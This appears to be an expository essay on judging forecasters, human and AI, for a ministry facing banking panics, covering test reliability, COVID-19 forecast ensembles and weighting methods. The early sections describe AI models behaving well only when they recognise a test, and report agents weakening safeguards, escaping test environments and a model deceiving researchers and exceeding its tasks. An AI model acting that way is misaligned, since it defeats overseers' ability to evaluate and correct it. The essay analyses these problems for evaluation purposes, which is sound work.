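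This is a smaller problem for tests of ability. A model that can't fix a piece of software won't manage it just because it has noticed the test, although it could do badly on purpose. It is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent will go beyond its permissions. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *r*. If it recognises a share *d* of the tests, then

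**rate of misbehaviour in tests = (1 − *d*) × *r*.**

If a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and behaves well in those, the tests will show only a tenth of its true rate of misbehaviour. If it gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, only the 100 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate is then 3 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. Even 3 per cent may be too low, because the tests the model mistakes for real use may be the mildest ones.

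If a model can recognize tests, this weakens the case for trusting it much more than the case for rejecting it. When a model misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, the ministry has good reason to expect trouble in use.

An AI agent might mistake a real panic for a test, since a bank's overnight collapse may look more like a test scenario than an ordinary working day. A model that behaves best when it thinks it is being tested would then behave well, but a model might also take less care over payments it believes are imaginary.

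### Incidents in 2026 and a shelved release

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, as EconoTimes reports.

In controlled tests, researchers had already seen leading models behave as if they were hiding their aims. That was a general warning, but the ministry needed a test that identified the model, the behaviour and roughly how often to expect it, and the news reports of these incidents don't mention one. OpenAI has said that controlled evaluations miss a lot. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that many of the behaviours the company looks for tend to appear only in long, realistic sessions in which the agent has many tools.

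An agent that behaves well in short tests may still do harm in longer sessions simply because it takes more steps. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 20-step test will reveal a harmful action 2 per cent of the time, while a 2,000-step working session will include at least one 86 per cent of the time. A company that relied on short tests could therefore be surprised by its agents even if they never recognised that they were being tested.

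In September, however, test results did stop a release that OpenAI had planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

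The case fits the pattern among economists, whose track records were more useful for rejecting the worst than for picking the best. We can't tell from it how accurate the tests were, because nobody will see how the model would have behaved with millions of users.

### A new version without a record

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, earlier the same month. Gangwar writes that the new version was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. A customer who trusted the new version because of the older model's record could have been badly wrong. An economist may change over the years, but a supplier can replace a model overnight with a different one that has almost the same name.

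The older model's record is still worth something as a starting estimate. If changes between versions are independent of errors in measuring the old one,

**(uncertainty about the new version)² = (uncertainty about the old version)² + (typical change between versions)².**

Suppose the old version succeeded in 80 per cent of 10,000 cases, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points, and that success rates typically differ by 3 points between versions. If we use the old record to estimate the new version's success rate, the uncertainty is √(0.4² + 3²), or about 3.0 points. A million more cases with the old version would hardly reduce it. Testing the new version on just 200 cases gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so those 200 cases are slightly better evidence than the entire old record.

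Track records also go out of date faster than they used to. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's successive models predicted unseen computer code before further training. Since early 2026 the error had been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022 to 2025, so it fell more in two months than it used to in a year. Better prediction of code doesn't translate directly into safer payments, but the pace suggests that an evaluation from last year describes a very different model from today's. An outdated record can also understate current ability. AI forecasters lost heavily on Metaculus in mid-2025 but nearly tied the following spring.

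The ministry can also unintentionally make a model's record less relevant by changing the software around it. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live contest that combined five language models with four trading programs, which differed in their instructions, memory and approach to risk. The choice of program affected the results more than the choice of model. A ministry that buys a model with an excellent record and gives it new instructions and tools therefore has a largely untested system. It should ask the supplier to keep the tested version available, and should not allow updates during a panic.

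### Copies that fail together

A supplier can run thousands of copies of one model, which makes the model's record look longer than it is. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 customer accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, each run by an agent based on the same model. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. If the luck of any two accounts had a correlation of 0.3, all 3,505 would provide about as much evidence as three independent accounts. The true correlation may be quite different because customers chose their own settings, but three weeks in one market is a short record for any number of copies.

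Using copies of one model also changes the risk. Suppose a panic produces a new kind of faulty payment, and each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to recognise it. The table compares 100 people whose mistakes are independent with 100 identical copies of a model.

| | 100 people | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who can't recognise the fault | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that everyone recognises it | 0.6% | 95% |
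| Chance that nobody recognises it | practically zero | 5% |

Human reviewers and copies of one AI agent have the same average error rate here, so the ministry would not see the difference in individual scores. A few of the human reviewers will almost certainly miss the fault, but others will catch it and can warn them. If the reviewers are all copies, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every faulty payment goes through and nobody raises the alarm.

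Real people are less independent than this. Economists, for example, collectively failed to forecast the recessions of 2009. Copies of a model are less alike if they have different instructions or see different information. Models from two suppliers may fail on the same cases, as separately written programs do, because both may have learned from much of the same text. The ministry can check by giving both models the same hidden faults to find. If each misses 5 per cent and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same fault about once in 400 cases. If both miss it once in 30, the second model adds little protection.

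### Rehearsing a thousand panics

AI systems have a great advantage over people because the ministry can test the same version again and again. It could put each candidate through 1,000 simulated panics, change one detail at a time, and erase the model's memory after each run so that it doesn't learn from practice. No economist could be tested this way, and few overseers could manage more than a handful of realistic drills.

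Repeating the test removes most of the luck from the scores. In the earlier example, the best of five people in a short drill had an expected crisis skill 0.59 standard deviations above the mean. If the ministry could raise the drill's reliability from 0.4 to nearly 1 by testing AI systems in many different simulated panics, that figure would rise to 0.93, assuming skill in the drill still had a correlation of 0.8 with skill in a real crisis.

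But as with the payment software, the results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real thing. If skill in the simulated panics correlated at only 0.4 with skill in a real one, the expected crisis skill would be 0.46, worse than with the single human drill, no matter how many panics the ministry simulated. A thousand scenarios by the same designers may also share a wrong assumption, such as that depositors queue at branches instead of moving their money by phone within hours. The ministry would learn more from 50 scenarios by several independent teams than from 1,000 variations on one scenario.

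On balance, an AI system's long record in ordinary use deserves less trust than a person's record of the same length, because an update to the system can make the record obsolete and copies of the system can make it look longer than it is. A recent test of the exact version in many different simulated emergencies could be better evidence than the ministry will ever have about a person, if the simulations resemble real emergencies and the model doesn't respond to them as it would to a game.

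The ministry could eventually measure that resemblance. If it stores every version it tests, including those it rejects, it can run them all on data from the next real panic. None of them will have read about the outcome, as long as the ministry blocks their access to later news. It could then compare the accuracy of dozens of models in the real panic with their scores in the simulations and in calm times, and so directly estimate the correlation between calm and crisis performance. This would work less well for agents that act than for forecasters, because an agent's decisions would have changed what happened next.

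## Picking one forecaster, weighting by record or averaging all

The ministry can combine forecasts from all its candidates, both people and AI systems, into a single forecast called an ensemble, rather than rely on one adviser. It can count everyone equally or give more weight to those with better records. The COVID-19 pandemic provides the best test of these choices, because dozens of teams forecast the same figures every week while conditions kept changing.

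### The US forecast hub

In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of weekly deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. It added reported cases in July. Universities, companies and government bodies sent in forecasts from their models, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble that became the basis of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) official forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains how the organisers decided to combine them.

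Each forecast was a set of up to 23 numbers that described a probability distribution. The organisers used the weighted interval score, which does for quantities roughly what the Brier score does for yes-or-no events. Lower scores are better. Narrow ranges lower the score, while an outcome outside a range adds a penalty that grows with its distance from the range. The organisers compared each model with a baseline that predicted no change from the latest week.

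Some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. JHUAPL-Bucky did well at the start of the Omicron wave but then overshot near the peak.

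The Hub first used the mean of all the forecasts, then switched to an equally weighted median in July 2020. If five models predict 100, 110, 120, 130 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,092 and the median is 120. Ray, Brooks and colleagues describe a case with such outliers in a 2021 post. After Ohio reported a large batch of older deaths in one week, about a third of the models predicted far more deaths than the state had ever had. The median remained plausible, but a weighted mean was far too high if it gave these models even a little weight.

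The organisers also tested weights based on past scores. Their main method had four steps.

1. Each week they scored every model on its forecasts over the previous 12 weeks, relative to the baseline.
2. They kept the ten best.
3. They gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score), so that a lower score earned a higher weight.
4. They chose the value of θ that would have produced the best ensemble over those weeks. If θ is 0, all ten count equally, and if it is very large, the best model gets nearly all the weight.

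The Hub adopted a weighted median for deaths in November 2021. In January 2022 it limited any one model to 30 per cent of the weight.

### Weights that helped with deaths but not with cases

Ray and colleagues compared weighted and equally weighted ensembles in two periods. They developed their methods during the first, so the results from the second are better evidence.

| Period | Deaths | Cases |
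|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to April 2021 | Weighting better | Weighting better |
| May 2021 to March 2022 | Weighting better | Weighting worse |

For deaths in the second period, the weighted median beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. For cases, the weighted median's average score was worse by about 2,400 cases.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can use a fall in cases to predict a fall in deaths. The models with the best records on deaths could often do this, and several stayed accurate for a long time. Cases have no such early signal. The models with the best records on cases often just extended the recent trend, which works well until the trend turns. Giving these models more weight made the ensemble overshoot further at the peaks.

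The weights also changed too late. The researchers calculated afterwards which weights would have been best each week, and found that these were only weakly related to the best weights of the week before. At the start of the Delta and Omicron waves, a model that predicted the rise in cases should have received a large share of the weight for case forecasts, which should then have shifted to other models as the peak approached. Instead, the weight given to that model rose just as its forecasts became poor.

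Limiting each model's weight improved case forecasts a lot, and limits of about 20 or 30 per cent worked best. Most of the improvement came near the peaks. The researchers chose the limits after seeing the data, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller in a new wave. The limit made little difference to forecasts of deaths, because the weights had rarely concentrated on one model.

The ministry can therefore check in advance whether a crisis question has a reliable early signal, as deaths do. If it does, the forecasters with better records may be those who use the signal well. Otherwise, they may be those who assume that this month will be like the last.

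### Results from Europe

A similar hub covered 32 European countries from March 2021. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) found that the hub's equally weighted ensemble beat 83 per cent of the individual models' scores for cases and 91 per cent for deaths. They also tried weighting models by their records. The table gives error relative to the no-change baseline, which scores 1.

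| Forecast | Equal mean | Weighted mean | Equal median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting corrected the mean's poor performance on deaths one week ahead, presumably by reducing the influence of models that sometimes produced wild forecasts. The median handled those forecasts just as well without using any records, and weighting did not improve it in any of these rows.

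The American weighting method did worse in Europe than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Many European teams covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten models with the best records had forecasts for a given country.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, analysed five European countries separately. Each week they selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the past four weeks, then combined them with and without weights. None of these methods consistently beat the median of all the models. Some small groups of models did better than the full set, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them in advance. Mixing different types of model also showed no clear advantage over using a single type. Adding models helped most up to about four, and the researchers advise organisers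 to take the unweighted median of about four to six, which is encouraging for a ministry with only five models to choose from.

### The case for weights

Taylor and Taylor (2023), *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, found more support for weighting by record. They examined forecasts of total deaths over 40 weeks up to January 2021. The median forecast was most useful in the early weeks, and the mean did better after that. As records accumulated, weighting each team in inverse proportion to its past error worked best.

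Taylor and Taylor's analysis of a longer period, *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (2022), directly tests picking one forecaster. For each state and week, the "previous best" method used only the model with the best record up to then. The table shows how much better or worse each method was than the mean.

| Method | Deaths each week | Total deaths so far |
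|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% better | 43% better |
| Weights inversely proportional to past error | 4% better | 23% better |
| Previous best | 20% worse | 18% better |

Picking the forecaster with the best previous record was worse than using either the median or the weighted average in both columns. It beat the mean on total deaths only because extreme forecasts had made the mean inaccurate. Weighting had one clear success, on 95 per cent ranges of weekly deaths, where it was 12 per cent better than the mean and the median was 8 per cent better.

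The researchers also tried a more flexible method, which adjusted how strongly the weights depended on past errors. For weekly deaths, its forecasts were 6 per cent better than the mean in the first half of the test but 3 per cent worse in the second, even though it had more data by then. The simpler weights beat the mean in both halves. If the ministry uses weights, this is a reason to keep them mild.

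The forecaster with the best record may also no longer be available. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that a model called LNQ-ens1 did better than all others on most measures of case forecasting. It stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, just before the Delta wave. The model combined three others, whose weights its makers adjusted by hand every week.

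### When everyone misses the turn

None of these methods can produce information that all the forecasters lack. Lopez and colleagues analysed 9.7 million case forecasts and found that, during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the true number fell inside the 95 per cent range less than half the time. The ensemble was among the most reliable forecasts, but it also failed during those phases. In the last case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the true figures fell outside the ensemble's range in most places, even one week ahead.

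Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters' errors share a cause. With twenty forecasters, averaging reduces the typical error by 62 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but by only 5 per cent if the correlation is 0.9. Forecasters who all extend the same trend have highly correlated errors when the trend breaks.

The median can also hide a correct warning. When only one model predicted the Delta wave, its forecast barely affected the median, just as the absurd forecasts for Ohio had little effect on it. The ministry should therefore look at the individual forecasts as well as the ensemble, and ask any forecaster who differs greatly from the others to explain why.

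The way the hubs combined forecasts could also hide disagreement. Suppose one economist expects a bank rescue to cost between $90 billion and $110 billion, and another expects between $190 billion and $210 billion. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives $140 billion to $160 billion, which both economists consider very unlikely. If the ministry instead assumes that each economist has an equal chance of being right, the range is about $92 billion to $208 billion. This is much less precise, but the ministry can see that it needs to prepare for either outcome. But one absurd forecast could make the range uselessly wide.

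### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists noticed long before the pandemic that carefully calculated weights often do no better than a simple average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than good weights would improve it.

Suppose an ensemble gives one forecaster a weight of *w* and another 1 − *w*, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If *w*\* is the best possible weight and *D* is the variance of the difference between their errors, then

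**expected squared error = lowest possible error + *D* × (*w* − *w*\*)².**

Equal weights set *w* at 0.5, so the accuracy they lose depends on how far *w*\* is from 0.5. Estimated weights match *w*\* on average, but any single estimate typically misses it by some amount. They are worth using only if that amount is smaller than the distance between *w*\* and 0.5.

For example, suppose the forecasters' errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 1.5. The better forecaster should get a weight of 0.6. The next table gives approximate results if the ministry estimates the weight from past errors.

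| Method | Typical error in the weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecaster alone | – | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Weights from 10 past forecasts | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Weights from 23 past forecasts | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Weights from 100 past forecasts | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Best possible weights | 0 | 0.60 |

Using both forecasters gives nearly all the benefit, and weighting them perfectly would add very little. With fewer than about 23 past forecasts, estimated weights do worse than equal ones.

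According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis reached the same conclusion in 2009 for cases where the best weights are close to equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the gain from even the best possible weights is often too small to offset the errors in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that standard tests can hardly distinguish two sets of weights on the same models, because variation in the models can hide the difference. A study that finds no gain from weighting may therefore have missed a small one.

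Old weights do even worse after a regime shift. Suppose the best weight in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in a panic. Compared with the new best weights, the old ones add more than twice as much error as equal weights do, even if they were perfect in calm times.

But equal weights are a mistake when one candidate is far worse than the others. If the variances in the example were 1 and 9, the average would have an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for the good forecaster alone. The ministry should therefore remove clearly bad candidates before averaging, and track records are most reliable for identifying them. Becker and colleagues note that their data included no clearly poor models, so their results aren't evidence against removing such candidates.

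### Changing the weights as outcomes arrive

The ministry could begin a panic with equal weights and change them as it learns who is doing well. The standard method is exponential weighting. After each round, such as a week's questions, each forecaster's weight is

**weight ∝ exp(−η × total loss so far),**

where ∝ means "proportional to", the loss is a score such as the Brier score, and η is the learning rate, which sets how quickly weights respond to losses. The US hub's formula has the same form, with θ as the learning rate, but uses only recent scores.

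The method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on luck, independent questions or a stable regime. For Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1 and a learning rate of at most 0.5, the weighted average of *n* forecasters satisfies

**total loss of the ensemble ≤ total loss of the best forecaster + (ln *n*)/η.**

The proof tracks the sum of the forecasters' weights, without rescaling them to add up to 1. Each weight starts at 1/*n*, and each round multiplies it by exp(−η × the forecaster's loss). At these learning rates, the shape of the Brier score ensures that whenever the ensemble loses an amount *L*, the sum shrinks to at most exp(−η*L*) times its previous size. After all the rounds, the sum is at most exp(−η × the ensemble's total loss), and it can't be smaller than the best forecaster's weight, which is (1/*n*) × exp(−η × that forecaster's total loss). Comparing these two bounds gives the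 guarantee.

With five forecasters and a learning rate of 0.5, the total extra loss is at most 3.2 points, or 0.03 per question over 100 questions. The ministry could also enter the simple average as a sixth forecaster, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) recommends. That raises the limit to only 3.6 points, and the ensemble then can't do much worse than the average either.

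The ensemble's guarantee is relative to the forecaster who is best over the whole period. In a crisis, the ministry needs the ensemble to do well compared with a forecaster who was mediocre for years and has just become the best.

### Fixed share

Suppose forecaster A loses 0.1 a round and forecaster B loses 0.3, and after 40 rounds their losses swap. The learning rate is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

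By the swap, A has lost 4 points and B has lost 12, so A's weight is e⁸ (about 3,000) times B's. B then makes up only 0.2 points on A each round, so plain exponential weighting takes 40 more rounds to give them equal weight. A longer calm period would keep the ensemble following the wrong forecaster for more rounds after the swap.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this with a small change known as fixed share. After each exponential update, every forecaster gives up a fixed share of their weight, and the others divide it equally. With two forecasters and a share of 5 per cent,

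**new weight of A = 0.95 × A's updated weight + 0.05 × B's updated weight,**

and the same goes for B with the letters exchanged. B's weight can no longer shrink to almost nothing, however long A stays ahead.

| Rounds since the swap | B's weight, plain method | B's weight, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 20 | 2% | 77% |
| 40 | 50% | 79% |

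Fixed share brings them level in five or six rounds. In return, the ensemble always gives some weight to the worse forecaster. Once the weights settle in calm times, its average loss is about 0.14 a round, compared with nearly 0.10 for the plain method. (These figures take the ensemble's loss as the weighted average of the two forecasters' losses. With Brier scores, averaging the forecasts does at least as well.)

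Fixed share also has a guarantee, and it compares the ensemble with the best sequence of forecasters, such as A for the first 40 rounds and B afterwards. With *n* forecasters, *T* rounds, *k* changes of leader and a share of α, the extra loss is at most

**(1/η) × [ln *n* + *k* ln((*n* − 1)/α) + (*T* − 1 − *k*) ln(1/(1 − α))].**

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing who is best at the start, the second is from not knowing when the leader will change or to whom, and the third is from sharing weight in rounds when the leader stays the same. For Brier scores, this again requires a learning rate of at most 0.5 if the ensemble simply averages the forecasts.

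The guarantee is weak for short records. With five forecasters, one change of leader, a learning rate of 0.5 and a share of 1 per cent, the extra loss over 100 questions could reach 0.17 per question, about the size of a typical Brier score. Over 1,000 questions, with a share of 0.1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.02. The ministry may never have 1,000 questions about panics, so how quickly the method adjusts after a change is a better reason to use it than the guarantee.

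### How much weight to share

The limit on the extra loss is lowest when the share is about the number of changes of leader the ministry expects, divided by the number of rounds. If rounds are monthly and the leader changes every five years, that share is 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent. The next table shows how different shares affect the example with A and B.

| Share moved each round | Calm loss per round, once settled | Rounds until level after the swap | Total loss over 80 rounds |
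|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain method) | 0.10 | 40 | 16.1 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 12 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 5–6 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 2 | 15.0 |

Keeping the weights equal throughout would lose 16.0 points, almost the same as the plain method. A share of 1 per cent loses the fewest points, in line with the rule, since there is one change in 80 rounds.

But the ministry may care more about errors in a panic than in calm times. With a share of 5 per cent, the ensemble has lost 1.3 points more than the plain method by the time of the swap, and takes 13 rounds to make up the difference. If an error in a panic does five times as much harm as one in calm times, it takes only five rounds. The argument for a larger share gets stronger as the harm from errors in a panic increases.

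A ministry that doesn't know how often the best forecaster changes can run several versions with different shares and combine them by exponential weighting. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* describes an automatic way to tune the share. The extra loss is the same as for someone learning a coin's bias while predicting its tosses, and it grows only slowly with the number of rounds.

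Real scores are also noisier than those of A and B. After five rounds, B has gained 1 point on A. If luck moved the gap by 0.5 points a round, luck alone could easily produce a gain that large. A faster method therefore also responds faster to luck, and the ministry can reduce this problem by lowering the learning rate.

The ministry should also avoid counting one event many times. Suppose a gloomy economist scores 0.2 points better than a rival on each of twenty questions about the same panic. If the ministry treats the questions as twenty rounds at a learning rate of 1, the economist's weight relative to the rival's rises 55-fold. If it averages the twenty scores and treats them as one round, the relative weight rises by only 22 per cent, which is more sensible because the twenty scores may reflect a single good judgement.

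### Outcomes that arrive late

The example so far assumes that the ministry learns each outcome before the next round. If outcomes arrive four rounds late, B needs nine or ten rounds instead of five or six to catch up with A under fixed share, because the ministry spends the first four rounds after the swap scoring forecasts made before it.

The guarantee also becomes weaker. One way to keep it is to maintain five sets of weights and use them in turn, so that the ministry knows the outcome of each set's last forecast before using that set again. Each set has its own extra loss, so the total can be up to five times as large.

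Delay would have limited any such method for the COVID-19 case forecasts, because a model that leads for only a few weeks may have lost its lead by the time it shows up in the scores. Reweighting helps only when the new ranking lasts longer than this delay plus the time the weights take to adjust. Ray and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to base weights on the current trend, giving a model more weight in phases like those in which it did well before. This avoids waiting for new scores but requires records from several earlier waves, and the ministry probably has too few such records for banking panics.

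The ministry can also misjudge who is ahead because some outcomes are known earlier than others. Suppose two economists forecast whether each of ten banks will fail within a year. One gives every bank a 20 per cent chance of failing and the other gives every bank 60. Three banks fail in the first month, and the other seven survive the year. After a month the second economist looks better, because only the failures have been settled, but over the full year the first is more accurate.

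| Questions scored | Economist who said 20% | Economist who said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The three failures, after one month | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| All ten banks, after a year | 0.22 | 0.30 |

A bank can fail at any time, but the ministry can't record it as a survivor until the year is over. If the ministry updates the weights as each outcome arrives, it will shift weight to the gloomier economist, who turns out to be less accurate. It can avoid this by asking whether each bank will fail within the next week and scoring all the forecasts on the same day.

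Official figures may also change after their first release. Ray and colleagues warn that models' relative scores can shift dramatically when the data change, so the ministry should recalculate the weights when revised figures arrive. It should test a weighting method on an old crisis using the figures available at the time, because revised data would make the method look better than it could have been.
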